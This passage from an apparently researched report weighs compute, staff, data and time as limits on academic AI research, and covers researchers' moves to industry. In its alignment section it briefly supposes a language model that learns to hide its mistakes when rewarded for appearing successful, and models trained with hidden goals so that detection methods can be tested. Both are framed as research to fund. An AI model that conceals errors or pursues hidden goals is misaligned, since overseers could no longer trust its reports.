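The survey can miss projects that researchers never consider because they lack the GPUs, and Gelles and Kinoshita largely accept this. They told AIhub that the key to their findings was that academics without much compute had already settled into subfields and projects that didn't need it. They added that more compute might still help the next set of researchers, or let people solve problems they can't solve now.

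Outsiders can't easily tell whether a researcher has adapted to a shortage or prefers a different kind of research. *The Trust Paradox* (2026), an interview study of how computer scientists use rankings of language models, includes a researcher who looked for areas where the models did badly instead of competing on crowded tests. That might be a way to manage without many GPUs, but it is also a sensible way to find something new.

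People adapt to shortages of staff and data too, so this doesn't necessarily mean that CSET's ranking is wrong. It could still understate compute, because compute is easier to plan around. A student can estimate how many GPUs a model will need before starting a project, and choose a different project if there aren't enough. They are less likely to foresee that a dataset will be full of errors or that a collaborator will leave for a job, so those problems lead to projects being abandoned partway through.

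This argument works less well for rejected projects. Researchers turn those down before they begin, when they can already see if they have too few GPUs, yet they still blamed compute less often than data or people. Projects so far out of reach that nobody considered them remain hidden.

### Equal hours on unequal chips

Surprisingly, academics and industry researchers in the survey reported using similar numbers of GPU-hours for their most compute-intensive project of the previous five years, but academics reported spending significantly less money on theirs.

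However, the amount of computing done in a GPU-hour depends on the GPU. In the Pythia timings described earlier, A100s were about four times as fast as the same number of gaming GPUs. If an academic had used the gaming GPUs and a company researcher had used the A100s for the same number of GPU-hours, the company researcher would have done about four times as much computing.

Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may have used slower GPUs, but still prefer hours to dollars because more people could report hours (332, against 261 for cost), cloud companies often give academics discounts, and someone using a university cluster may report a cost of zero. These are good reasons to distrust the spending figures, but they don't make hours on different GPUs comparable. Also, 18% of industry researchers and 9% of academics gave neither number. If those industry researchers were mostly heavy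 users with something to keep confidential, the comparison would make the two groups look more similar than they are.

Other answers suggest a growing gap. Academics were significantly more likely than industry researchers to say that their need for compute had outgrown their access to it over the previous two years, but they were not significantly more worried about the next decade. Gilbert + Tobin's *The AI innovation race*, a law firm's summary of the full report, adds that 35% of academics considered better computing an important reason to leave for industry, while 70% said the same of better pay.

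### Has ChatGPT made the results out of date?

At the webinar, the moderator, Tim Hwang, raised the objection that language models were the most important development in AI and were also the models that needed huge amounts of compute. Musser replied that governments normally fund many kinds of basic research without trying to guess which will matter most. In an opinion piece for The Hill, *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT*, Musser also argued that language models gave a misleading picture of the field. They made up about three-quarters of the most recent notable models with known compute, but far fewer than three-quarters of researchers worked on them.

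That was probably a fair description of the survey's respondents. Of these, 151 listed computer vision as a field, 143 natural language processing, 80 reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 72 robotics, and some listed more than one.

That defence is weaker now that so many academics study foundation models. Hao and colleagues counted 4,851 academic papers about them at eight conferences between 2022 and 2024, compared with 1,425 from industry. Some academics also have to satisfy reviewers who expect experiments on larger models than they can afford. A researcher interviewed for *The Trust Paradox* described such requests, and a respondent to CSET's survey made a similar complaint in 2022.

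Still, academics can study language models without training them. Most of the papers that Hao and colleagues counted used existing open models, such as Meta's Llama, and the median paper needed only four GPUs. The shift to language models has probably made compute the main limit for more academics, but it hasn't necessarily reversed the ranking for the typical lab.

The respondents expected compute to matter less in future than it had in the past. While 59% strongly agreed that more compute had driven the past decade's progress in AI, only 40% strongly agreed that it would drive the next decade's. For better algorithms, the share rose from 31% to 53%. According to Gilbert + Tobin, CSET warned that these answers might partly reflect researchers' own interests, since they tend to find new ideas more satisfying than bigger computers. Companies, however, have kept rapidly increasing the compute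 they use to train notable models.

Only 35% strongly agreed that having more researchers in the field would drive progress, the lowest figure for any of the five factors. Many of those who would spend their own money on hiring first therefore didn't expect a larger workforce to do much for AI as a whole. These views are consistent if they wanted a particular skilled person for a particular project.

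### What newer surveys add

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked academic AI researchers to rank compute against staff, data and time. When Allen and Taufer wrote about access to computing research in November 2026, they still took their figures on academics' GPUs from the 2024 survey by Khandelwal and colleagues. That survey didn't compare compute with other inputs. Allen and Taufer argue that time is scarce as well as money, and propose new surveys to test their concerns.

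The large recent surveys cover every academic field. The publisher Elsevier surveyed more than 3,000 researchers in 113 countries in 2025, and only 45% said they had enough time for research. About a third expected funding in their field to grow, but only 11% did in North America, according to Academica's *Research pressures rising as time, funding decline*. Ithaka S+R's *Buffeted by Change, Researchers Seek Continuity and Investment* (2026) surveyed about 4,000 US academics in late 2025. It found that access to resources varied widely and that universities had little capacity to cope with a long withdrawal of federal money. These results make it more plausible that machine learning researchers also lack time and money, but they don't cover GPUs.

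There is even less evidence about alignment, because CSET didn't report separate results for alignment researchers. In The Hill, Musser said that safety research wasn't necessarily very compute-intensive, and gave as examples research on attacks that make AI systems misbehave and on how models work internally. That is true of much alignment research, but experiments on the largest models can need a lot of compute.

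In Prolific's *What AI practitioners told us about the real bottleneck in AI development*, 30% of practitioners named problems with human feedback as their biggest bottleneck in safety and alignment work, 24% named evaluation, 22% gaps in theory, and 15% compute and other resources. But Prolific sells access to people who provide human feedback, so it had a commercial interest in the answer that came first. The practitioners it surveyed may also have very different resources from a university lab.

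*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) is a more careful survey of one type of safety research, studies with human participants, such as experiments on whether a chatbot can manipulate its users. In it, 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, about 71% of them in academia, rated what had got in the way of such studies. On a scale from 0 to 4, lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3, lack of participants 1.8 and lack of collaborators 1.7. The 32 technical researchers also rated lack of time highest, at 2.7, and lack of funding second, at 2.1.

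Compute wasn't among the barriers they rated, so the results don't show where it would have ranked. Time may also rank unusually high because recruiting participants and getting ethics approval are slow. After running large studies with people, one interviewee's colleague wanted to go back to building automated tests, which would produce a finished result in a few months.

A lack of money can still prevent such a study. Another interviewee had a fully developed proposal for an experiment on how people and AI systems interact, but couldn't run it, at an estimated $300,000, after losing a major grant. The interviewee whose colleague wanted to go back to automated tests put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000, presumably excluding salaries.

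## Does more computing power produce more or better research?

Extra compute led to more research in the two settings where economists have tested its effect most convincingly, American supercomputing since 2015 and the first university computers in the 1950s and 1960s. Neither study covers machine learning, where the only evidence is correlations that are fairly weak and could overstate or understate the effect of compute.

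### GPUs and citations

Chen and colleagues, whose hardware figures for language-processing papers appeared earlier, also ranked those papers for each year from 2020 to 2023 by GPU capability, meaning the GPUs' combined maximum speed. Each year's top fifth had 84% to 90% of the total capability but 27% to 32% of the citations.

These shares imply that the average paper in the top fifth had 21 to 36 times as much hardware as the average paper in the rest, and 1.5 to 1.9 times as many citations. Papers with more GPUs got more citations, but the difference in citations was much smaller than the difference in hardware.

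Some of that difference comes from the subject and the size of the team. After adjusting for these and for the year and conference, Chen and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing capability was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentile points in citations (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.8). A tenfold increase from four A100s to forty would have cost roughly $765,000 at 2024 prices. That is a lot to pay for three or four percentile points, although a lab would use the machines for many papers.

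Compute looks more valuable on measures that give more weight to highly cited papers. Ten times the computing capability was associated with about 61% more citations in a model of raw citation counts, and with a 3.8 percentage point higher chance of reaching the top 10%. Moving from the 98th to the 99.9th percentile can take hundreds of extra citations, but it adds only 1.9 points to a paper's percentile. If compute mainly helps a few papers become very influential, percentiles will understate its value. However, when Chen and colleagues used a percentile from the database OpenAlex, which has a different comparison group, the rise was only 1.3 points and could easily have been due to chance.

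They also emphasise that capability explained only about 0.4% of the variation in citation percentiles. This figure is little help in estimating what another GPU would add. Citations depend on so many things, including luck, that an input could help every paper and still explain very little of the variation.

Hao and colleagues found that, among papers about foundation models, citations correlated only modestly with the number of GPUs and more strongly with total computing speed. They also compared accepted papers with about 600 rejected or withdrawn ones from ICLR, a large machine learning conference. The rejected papers had fewer GPUs and smaller teams on average, but the two distributions were very similar. In their introduction, they link GPUs to higher acceptance rates at all eight conferences they studied. Their data can't support that, because only ICLR published its rejections.

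Supercomputers are more strongly associated with unusual work. *AI and Supercomputing are Powering the Next Wave of Breakthrough Science* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) examines more than five million AI papers across 27 fields. It estimates that a paper combining AI with a supercomputer had a 16% chance of introducing a term that later papers reused, compared with 7% to 8% for papers with only one of the two and about 5% for papers with neither. These estimates adjust for the researchers' affiliations and earlier citations. But researchers often have to persuade a committee to give them supercomputer time, so the projects that got it may have been more promising from the start.

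### Better hardware or better researchers?

Successful researchers attract more GPUs, students and citations, which makes compute look more useful than it is. Among the papers with enough data, the gain from ten times the capability fell from 3.1 to 2.7 percentile points when Chen and colleagues adjusted for the authors' earlier citations and their institutions' standing. These measures can't capture everything that makes a lab good.

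Comparisons of whole universities have the same problem. *Assessing the value of advanced computing infrastructure for supporting research* (Snapp-Childs, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2010 study by Apon and others, in which universities that owned one of the world's 500 fastest computers had more publications and grant income.

Looking only at published papers can also hide a real benefit of compute. Suppose half of the papers submitted to a conference use a lot of compute, and half of those papers and half of the rest have a good idea. Every paper gets 10 citations, plus 20 for a good idea and 10 for a lot of compute. The conference accepts only papers with a good idea, a lot of compute, or both.

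All the accepted papers with little compute then have a good idea, so they get 30 citations each. Half of the accepted papers with a lot of compute get 20 citations and half get 40, so they also average 30. Compute seems to make no difference, even though it adds 10 citations to every paper that has it.

The data on language-processing papers could understate the value of compute for other reasons too. Chen and colleagues compare papers on the same topic, which is fairer but leaves out any benefit from moving to a popular topic that needs more GPUs. Their data also include the hardware each paper listed but not how long it ran. Eight GPUs could have run for an afternoon or three months, and this kind of imprecision usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is.

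Published papers also leave out the projects labs never attempted, and comparing papers doesn't show whether more GPUs would let a lab write three papers instead of two.

A better test needs something that changes a lab's compute for reasons unrelated to the lab's quality. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) uses one candidate, the unexpected success of the GPU-trained model AlexNet in a 2012 image-recognition contest. But it studies which organizations then took part in AI research, not how more GPUs affect a given lab's research. The best evidence on that question comes from other sciences.

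### When XSEDE ran short of computer time

XSEDE was the NSF's national network of supercomputers until ACCESS replaced it in 2022. *Innovation Under Resource Constraints* (Boudou and McKeon, 2024) relies on XSEDE's unusual way of allocating computing time.

Researchers applied every quarter, with a detailed plan and usually with test runs on the machine they wanted to use. A committee of about 60 scientists then recommended how much time each project needed. The reviewers made these judgements without knowing how much time was available. In most quarters the recommendations added up to more than the machines could provide, so XSEDE's staff reduced them with a formula:

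$$\text{Award} = (1-G)\,(R_n + F R_o)\times \text{Size}$$

$R_n$ is the part of the recommended time tied to NSF funding, and $R_o$ is the rest. $F$ gives priority to NSF-funded work, and the size term cuts large awards by more than small ones. $G$ is the general cut, which depends on how much time everyone needs and how much is available. Before the size adjustment, a fully NSF-funded project gets 90% of its recommended time if $G$ is 0.1 and 60% if $G$ is 0.4.

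An applicant has little control over $G$. Boudou and McKeon therefore compared grants in the same field that started in the same year, adjusting for the recommended amount and the share of NSF funding. The remaining differences in the share of recommended time that projects received should be close to random. Consistent with this, they had no significant relationship with the lead researcher's seniority, type of university, earlier papers or earlier citations.

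The sample has 711 grants from 2015 to 2022, of which 523 could be used in the main comparison. One in ten received 59% or less of the recommended time, and at least a quarter received all of it.

Receiving ten percentage points more of the recommended computing time led to about 9% more papers (95% confidence interval roughly 4% to 15%). Boudou and McKeon report a 15% increase, but their coefficient (0.902, for the logarithm of the number of papers) implies 9%. By the same calculation, a project that received all of its recommended time would produce about 45% more papers than one that received 59% of it.

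Another version of the estimate implies that 10% more computing time produces about 6% more papers. The mean grant received 35.7 million core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core running for one hour) and produced 6.4 papers, or about 5.6 million core-hours per paper. Because papers increase by a smaller percentage than computing time, an additional paper would take more than this average, about 9 million core-hours, or $90,000 at an assumed price of one cent per core-hour. This is only a rough figure, because a few enormous projects dominate the averages.

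The extra papers were not noticeably better or worse. They appeared in journals of similar standing, and average citations per paper didn't change significantly. But they covered more topics per paper on average, and other XSEDE users had studied those topics less.

Boudou and McKeon also report that extra time made each grant's broadest paper broader and its least-cited paper less cited. Part of this may simply reflect a larger number of papers, since the broadest of eight papers will tend to be broader than the broadest of six even if the research itself is no different.

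The study doesn't report which kinds of researcher gained most. About 80% of the grants went to researchers at R1 universities, and only about 20% to researchers with less than eight years' experience. The results are therefore weak evidence about small colleges, or about professors who have never used a supercomputer.

The main weakness is that the count includes only papers that credited XSEDE or that researchers reported to it. Someone who received less time might have run the work on a university cluster and published it anyway, without mentioning XSEDE. Some of the apparent gain would then reflect where the work was run, not how much was published. Boudou and McKeon argue that such researchers had few alternatives, and those they interviewed said ordinary university clusters were too small. That is believable for huge simulations, but less so for a project that fits on four GPUs.

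The study also measures the value of compute to people who already had almost everything else: a question, working code, a plan that reviewers had approved and, in most cases, a grant. A lab that still needed to hire a student would probably have gained much less.

### The first campus computers

In *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, Aldighieri and Malpassi studied a much bigger change, a university getting its first digital computer. Between 1951 and 1969, 184 US research universities did so. The machines were so expensive that similar universities often got them years apart. New York University had a UNIVAC I in 1952 through a joint venture with the Atomic Energy Commission, while the University of Chicago didn't get one until 1958, when the manufacturer donated it. Researchers could rarely make much use of another university's computer, so their access depended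 on where they worked.

Aldighieri and Malpassi used differences in how much each subject needed computers. Comparing only universities with and without computers could be misleading, because a university that was buying a computer might also have been hiring more scientists. The researchers measured a subject's need by how many of its papers from 1940 to 1944 mentioned calculation by hand or with mechanical devices. Universities didn't have digital computers yet, so the arrival of computers can't have affected the measure.

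Their main method is called a triple difference. The growth rates in this example are invented:

| | University that gets a computer | University still waiting for one |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in calculation-heavy subjects | 50% | 25% |
| Growth in other subjects | 20% | 15% |
| Difference | 30 points | 10 points |

The estimated effect is 30 minus 10, or 20 percentage points. Comparing subjects within a university removes the effect of anything that helped all of them equally, such as a generous donor. Subtracting the gap at universities still waiting for a computer removes the effect of anything that helped calculation-heavy subjects everywhere, such as Cold War spending on physics. The estimate would still be wrong if universities tended to get their own extra physics funding around the time they got a computer.

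Ten years after a computer arrived, publications in the more calculation-heavy physical sciences had risen by about 15% relative to the other physical sciences, and citations per paper by about 22%. In the social sciences, the figures were about 10% and 32%. The results for the life and health sciences were inconclusive, perhaps because the wartime measure was worse at predicting which of those subjects would use computers.

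Aldighieri and Malpassi also estimated the total change in each subject, using a simpler comparison between universities that had a computer and those that didn't yet. Publications rose by about 31% in subjects that involve a lot of calculation (the 90th percentile) and by about 17% in subjects that involve little (the 10th percentile). Citations per paper rose by about 51% and 24%, respectively.

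The 17% is probably too high to be due to computers alone. Ten years after installation, only about 10% of a university's searchable papers mentioned computers, and the share would have been lower in subjects that involved little calculation. Some research may have used computers without the paper mentioning them, but these universities were probably also growing for other reasons. The 14-point gap between the two groups is more convincing, and is close to the triple-difference estimate of 15% for the physical sciences.

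Some of the extra papers also came from additional researchers, as the number of authors rose in calculation-heavy subjects relative to others. Aldighieri and Malpassi found no fall in the other subjects, which is evidence against researchers simply switching subjects. But if universities with computers attracted physicists from universities without them, the estimate would partly reflect research that moved between universities.

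### Problems that were waiting for a computer

Lewis Fry Richardson described how to calculate a weather forecast in 1922, but nobody could do the arithmetic fast enough for the forecast to be useful until researchers used a digital computer in 1950. Crystallographers likewise knew how to work out a protein's structure from X-ray measurements before they had a machine that could handle the calculations. John Kendrew and Max Perutz used the EDSAC computer at Cambridge to help them determine protein structures, work for which they won the 1962 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

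Aldighieri and Malpassi found signs that such cases were common. Papers that mentioned computers cited more work that other researchers had neglected for years. The gains also arrived within a few years, which would be surprising if scientists had needed to think of new questions first. Simulation and work on methods grew as a share of research, while observational and experimental work shrank.

XSEDE's applicants also had problems ready to compute, since they had to show what they would run and how long it would take. In both cases, compute went to people who knew what to do with it and whose research was held up by calculation, so each extra hour was worth a lot. The same hour would have been worth much less to a scientist with no calculation to run.

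Citations per paper rose after campuses got their first computers, but not when XSEDE's users received more time. A campus's first computer let researchers answer whole kinds of question that they couldn't before. Researchers who already have a supercomputer have probably run their most promising calculations, so additional time goes to less promising ones. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the diminishing returns in the XSEDE data.

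### How far does this apply to machine learning?

The 15 most common fields in the XSEDE sample included materials research, biophysics and astronomy, but not machine learning. Systems listed as GPU machines accounted for only about 6% of the computing time on the ten most used machines. Most AI research doesn't use supercomputers. Bianchini and colleagues found that only about 1% of AI papers in 2024 acknowledged one.

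A bigger difference is that companies now work on many of the same problems as academic labs, with far more compute. A machine learning student has to worry that a company will get the same result first, which a crystallographer working on a protein in 1955 did not. Extra GPUs may let the student finish a paper, but the paper adds less to what people know if a company has already done the experiment or is about to.

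Companies also create research problems that suit academics. When a company releases a model that anyone can download, researchers can immediately test existing ideas on it, and many of those tests need only a few GPUs. Such a release is probably the closest thing in machine learning to a university getting a new computer. A modest amount of compute could then be very productive, particularly for labs that have the code ready.

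But a typical lab would probably gain less from extra compute than XSEDE's users did. Many machine learning researchers can choose a question that fits their hardware, while a scientist simulating a galaxy has less choice.

Part of any gain may also come at other labs' expense. If reviewers expect experiments on models as large as those other labs use, a lab with more GPUs will find it easier to publish, but giving every lab more GPUs could just raise the model size reviewers expect. Reviewers don't have to expect this, and the Conference on Language Modeling asks them to remember that most researchers lack large-scale compute.

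Extra GPUs are of little use to a lab that studies a company's closed model over the internet. Chen and colleagues point out that such research depends on access to the model and a budget for using it. Money for queries may be as valuable to that lab as GPU-hours are to another.

### Which alignment experiments fit the pattern?

Neither causal study covers alignment research, so any claim about the effect there is an inference. More computing power would probably help most with experiments that researchers already know how to do but can't afford to run often enough.

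Suppose a student has found that one small language model learns to hide its mistakes when training rewards it for appearing successful. The next step is to check whether the result was a fluke and whether it also occurs in larger models. Testing four model sizes with five training runs each takes 20 runs, and the student can reuse most of the code. If a run averages 500 GPU-hours, the total is 10,000 GPU-hours, or about $30,000 at $3 per GPU-hour including overhead. That is half the cost of a student for a year, excluding tuition.

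To test methods for detecting hidden goals, researchers train models to have such goals and check whether the methods find them. A test on fifty of these models is much more informative than a test on two. Researchers who study what happens inside models often want to apply a technique that worked on a small model to a much larger one. Compute may well be the obstacle in both cases, although running large models can also take engineering skill that a lab doesn't have.

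Buying the same 10,000 GPU-hours would be a mistake for a lab that hasn't yet worked out how to tell a hidden mistake from an honest one, because it couldn't interpret the results of its twenty training runs. It would also be a mistake for much theoretical work, and for studies in which the slow part is recruiting people or writing realistic test tasks. A small pilot, like the test runs that XSEDE expected, is a cheap way to find out whether an experiment is ready.

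A company can repeat the student's experiment on bigger models than any university can train, so the academic version is most valuable when the company is unlikely to run the experiment or publish the results. The lab also can't answer a question about the inner workings of a closed model unless the company gives it access, however many GPUs the lab has.

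## What does competition from companies take from academic labs?

Companies hire away some professors, recruit new PhDs who might have become postdocs or professors, and take up some of the time of professors who stay. The numbers are large, but they overstate the loss to labs, because most PhD students would eventually leave their lab anyway and some academics who work part-time for a company bring resources back.

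### A smaller share of a larger field

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) has the most complete figures. It matches people who published AI papers to US Census Bureau employment records for 2001 to 2021, and so follows 42,000 AI researchers from job to job, including those who had stopped publishing. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019.

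"Industry" here means any main job outside a university, and people count as researchers from their first paper onwards. A software engineer who published one paper as a student could therefore be one of the 68%. Industry's share of AI papers rose much less, from 27% to 32%.

The number of academic AI researchers in the data roughly tripled over the period, from about 3,800 to 12,000. The number in industry grew more, from 3,500 to 22,500.

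Pay in industry and academia diverged most at the top. In 2015 dollars, the earnings needed to be in the top 1% rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021 in industry, and from $301,000 to $392,000 in academia. The industry figures leave out unexercised stock options. The data end before ChatGPT came out, so the gap is probably wider now.

The share of academic AI researchers who moved to industry each year rose from 2.2% around 2010 to 3.4% in the early 2020s. Most of those who moved were young. In 2021, 6.6% of researchers under 40 left, compared with 1.1% of those aged 40 or over. However, the younger group includes PhD students on a university payroll, so some of those who left were finishing their degrees.

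### When a professor leaves

In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2022) searched LinkedIn and found 211 AI professors at North American universities who joined or founded a company between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 141 left their university completely and 70 kept a post there. One professor left in 2004, compared with 40 in 2017 and 40 in 2018. The true numbers are probably higher, because the search found only about 71% of the AI professors at four universities they checked.

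The average university in the data had seven AI professors, so losing even one could matter a lot. The professors who left were also increasingly prominent. By 2018 they accounted for almost 19% of the citations to AI professors at their universities, up from about 5% between 2005 and 2011.

Professors seem to have kept leaving for companies. In July 2026 The Atlantic identified more than 80 current and former professors at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind, according to TuttoTech's *Le Big Tech svuotano le università* (2026). The count includes economists, physicists and philosophers, so it isn't comparable with Gofman and Jin's.

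Some professors come back. Akcigit and colleagues found that about 70% of the researchers who left academia were still in industry after five years, which suggests that roughly 30% had returned. But Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most colleagues now on leave at AI companies to stay there, according to 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* (2026). Gonzalez said it would be very hard to give up a company's resources and return to working with poorly equipped graduate students.

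The best evidence on how professors' departures affect students is about the startups those students later create. Gofman and Jin studied 504 founders of AI startups who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018. When a university lost more of its tenured AI professors, fewer of its later graduates founded AI startups, and those startups raised less money. A one-standard-deviation increase in the departure rate was associated with nearly 5% fewer founders and 20% less early funding.

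The timing suggests that teaching was the reason. Departures four to six years before a student graduated had an effect, and many of those students would have arrived after the professor had left. Departures one to three years before graduation had no significant effect. Gofman and Jin found no similar effect on startups in other parts of information technology, so a general decline at these universities is a less likely explanation. They also found no sign that the best new PhD students went elsewhere, as measured by how many winners of prestigious AI fellowships enrolled.

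Startups are a poor measure of research, though. If students who miss out on an expert's teaching start fewer companies, they may also do weaker research, but the study didn't test this. The lack of an effect from recent departures also doesn't show that existing students are unharmed. A student whose supervisor leaves in the third year may lose months finding another one and changing topic, and still start a company later.

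Companies sometimes give money to the universities they hire from, which can keep a research group going for a while but doesn't replace a professor who stops supervising. *연구실서 빅테크로… 기업에 쏠리는 AI 인재·연산자원* (이, 2026) reports that Google donated $600,000 to Geoffrey Hinton's research group at Toronto shortly before announcing in 2013 that it had bought the startup Hinton had founded with two students. At the Vermont cost, that would pay for about ten years of a PhD student's time. When DeepMind hired seven people from two Oxford startups, it gave the university research funding worth millions of dollars, and three professors kept joint posts.

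### New PhDs who go to companies instead

Many more young researchers than professors leave. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) linked the publications of about 150,000 computer scientists to their online career profiles. Among those who finished a PhD in 2005, 26% were in tenure-track jobs (posts that can become permanent) three years later, and 5% worked for Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM. For the 2020 graduates, the figures were 15% and 11%. The 11% doesn't include everyone who joined a leading AI company, because OpenAI and Anthropic weren't counted.

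This doesn't prove that companies outbid universities for future professors. If universities had hired the same number of people each year while the number of PhDs grew by 73%, the tenure-track share would also have fallen from 26% to 15%. But the shift was at least as sharp among graduates of the top 50 departments, who normally have the best chance of an academic job.

Miserocchi and colleagues used the reviews published by ICLR, a machine learning conference, to test whether companies recruit people because of their research. Three or four reviewers score each paper from 1 to 10, and an editor makes the final decision. Papers with middling scores may be accepted or rejected, so some authors get published while others with very similar papers don't.

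The study covers authors who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020 and weren't at a top firm the year before. Because accepted authors had better scores and stronger careers to begin with, Miserocchi and colleagues gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled them in age, education, earlier publications, previous jobs, and their papers' typical and lowest scores. They then compared how many people in each group moved to a top firm.

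Having a paper accepted raised the chance of working at a top firm by 2.9 percentage points one year after the conference, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the second and third years. The increase was largest for students and postdocs, reaching 9.4 points in the third year. For other academics, it was about 2 points.

Even after the weighting, rejected papers had an average score of 6.16, which was 0.38 points below that of accepted papers, so some of the effect could reflect better research rather than the publication itself. But the weighting had narrowed the gap from about 2 points, and several other ways of matching authors gave similar results.

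Acceptance also made female students and postdocs about 7 percentage points more likely to have a tenure-track job one to two years later, with no lasting increase in moves to top firms. The pattern was reversed for male students and postdocs.

These results imply that when a lab helps a student publish a good paper, it also makes a company more likely to hire that student. The student usually still finishes the PhD, but the lab loses a possible postdoc who might have supervised younger students, and the field may lose a future professor. A grant can pay a postdoc's salary, but the professor still has to find somebody good who wants the job.

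### Professors who work for both

Some professors keep their university job and work for a company on the side. According to Akcigit and colleagues, the share of academic AI researchers with a second job outside academia rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021. The share of earnings that came from these jobs rose from 6.3% to 7.6%. Both shares are too low because the records leave out independent consultants.

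These figures don't show how much time labs lost, since a well-paid adviser can earn 7.6% of their income in a few hours. But even a little time can matter in a lab that is short of supervision. If the professor in the 3.5-project lab described earlier consulted for one day a month, or about 100 hours a year, and all of those hours came out of supervision, the lab would finish 2.5 projects instead. It might lose nothing if the hours came out of evenings or teaching.

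Other arrangements take much more of a professor's time. *I, Google* (Yue, 2023) describes how Joelle Pineau split her week equally between McGill University and Facebook's AI lab and gave up teaching. Her research at McGill tended to be on healthcare, with funding from Google, Samsung and Huawei. Such an arrangement could leave a lab with more money but less of its professor's attention.

Yue studied 3,965 researchers who had listed both a university and a company as affiliations on the same paper. On average, papers at top AI conferences had 115 citations if a company was involved and 38 if not. But companies tend to hire people whose work already gets cited a lot, so Yue compared papers that the same person published in the same year, some with company colleagues and others with university colleagues.

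Most of the gap disappeared, but the papers with company involvement still had 12% to 44% more citations, depending on the statistical method, and were much more likely to be among the most cited. The advantage was larger for companies that published more research, which fits Yue's explanation that companies provide data, engineers and computing power.

Yue calls this a conditional correlation, not a causal effect. A researcher might take their most promising idea to the company because it has the GPUs to test it, and the company might keep weak papers from being published. Papers with company involvement were also more likely to be about computer science and language processing, and less likely to be about medicine, biochemistry or physics. The extra citations therefore don't necessarily mean a joint post helps the academic lab's own projects. It probably helps most when the company lets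 the professor's students use its resources too.

### Fewer papers, but perhaps not fewer results

Researchers who leave universities for industry publish much less. Akcigit and colleagues compared people who moved from academia to industry and stayed at least four years with similar people who moved between universities. Three years after the move, those in industry published about 65% fewer papers a year relative to the comparison group. They had averaged 2.1 papers a year before moving, so the difference is roughly 1.4 papers a year.

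They also filed 530% more patents, but their earlier average was only 0.06 a year, so the increase was about 0.3 patents a year. Patents therefore replaced only a small part of the missing papers, though companies also do research that they neither patent nor publish.

Comparing people who all changed jobs is better than comparing leavers with people who stayed, because changing jobs can disrupt anyone's work. But someone who no longer wants to write papers has a reason to choose a company, and might have published less at a university too. Publication trends before the move were similar in the two groups, which is somewhat reassuring.

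Miserocchi and colleagues found a similar pattern among computer scientists who joined the six top firms. Five years after the move, they published about 46% fewer AI papers and 65% fewer papers in other areas than people who took tenure-track jobs. From this, Miserocchi and colleagues calculated that about 1,050 AI papers a year are missing because researchers chose top firms over academia, plus 1,978 in other parts of computer science. For scale, the earlier comparison of hardware at NeurIPS 2021 covered 2,333 papers.

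They warn that the estimate could be too high if researchers publish unusually many papers to attract a company, because their output would have fallen afterwards anyway. It could also be too low, if their output was already on course to keep rising.

The estimate also assumes that each person who joined a top firm could have had a tenure-track job. Universities have a limited number of these, and when one candidate goes to Google, the university usually hires another, who also writes papers. The loss is then only the difference between what the two would have published, which could be small. It is closer to the full amount if the post stays empty or if the university would have created one specially for the person who left. Because universities usually hire someone else, 1,050 is probably too high an estimate of the whole field's loss.

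The missing papers may not be the most important ones. People who joined top firms became more likely to publish AI papers that rank in the most cited 10%, but less likely to publish papers that highly cited in other areas. But *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, by Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025), reports that researchers' work tends to become less novel and less influential after they move to industry. Both findings could be true if companies produce a few very influential papers and many unremarkable ones, but the studies also use different samples and methods.

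None of these studies reports separate results for alignment. A researcher who joins a company's safety team may still do alignment research, with access to models that no university has. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematics professor at the University of Toronto, announced a move to OpenAI's safety division in July 2026, minutes after winning mathematics' most prestigious award. His departure from Toronto may have increased the number of people working on alignment.

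Publishing may also have fallen less in alignment than in other areas. TuttoTech reports that the research AI companies still publish tends to be about safety rather than what their most advanced models can do. But a company can choose which safety results to release, and researchers who work there full-time no longer train PhD students. A funder who mainly wants more alignment research therefore has less reason to worry about these moves than one who wants independent checks on companies or more people trained to carry out those checks.

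### Companies run short of compute too

Many academics move to companies partly to get more computing power, but a company's total stock of chips is a poor guide to how much one employee can use. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026) describes researchers at Google competing for chips with its search business, its cloud customers and the teams building its main AI model, Gemini.

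Andrew Dai, who worked in Google's AI lab, wanted to build models better at understanding images. He concluded that Google wouldn't provide enough compute for the project and left to found a startup. Dai said that one large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and that some people abandoned theirs. Researchers who wanted more chips often chose short-term questions that might improve the next version of Gemini.

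These accounts come from people who left, several of whom now run competing companies, so they may not be typical. Google says it has a rigorous process for giving compute to its most important priorities. A Google researcher who considers their share of chips too small may still have far more than a professor with four GPUs.

But the accounts do suggest that universities can still offer researchers more freedom to choose their questions. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023 and is now chief scientist at Goodfire, a startup that studies the inner workings of AI models, said that some researchers at top labs work on language models because those are the priority, even if their interests lie elsewhere. A professor with a small, reliable supply of GPUs can use them on a question that no company considers urgent, which may appeal to some alignment researchers even at a much lower salary.

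### What $10 million would buy

A funder could try to keep a star professor by paying the difference between a company's salary and the university's. In 2021, the threshold for the top 1% was $1.94 million at companies and $392,000 at universities, a difference of about $1.5 million a year. At that rate, $10 million would keep one professor for about six and a half years.

These figures are in 2015 dollars, however, and US prices have risen by roughly 40% since then. The same gap is now about $2.2 million, so the money would last only 4.6 years. If the university charged 50% overhead on the extra salary, the money would last about three years.

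At Vermont's cost of $61,020 a year per PhD student, $10 million would fund about 164 student-years before tuition, enough for about 33 five-year PhDs. At UNC's figure, it would fund about 152 student-years.

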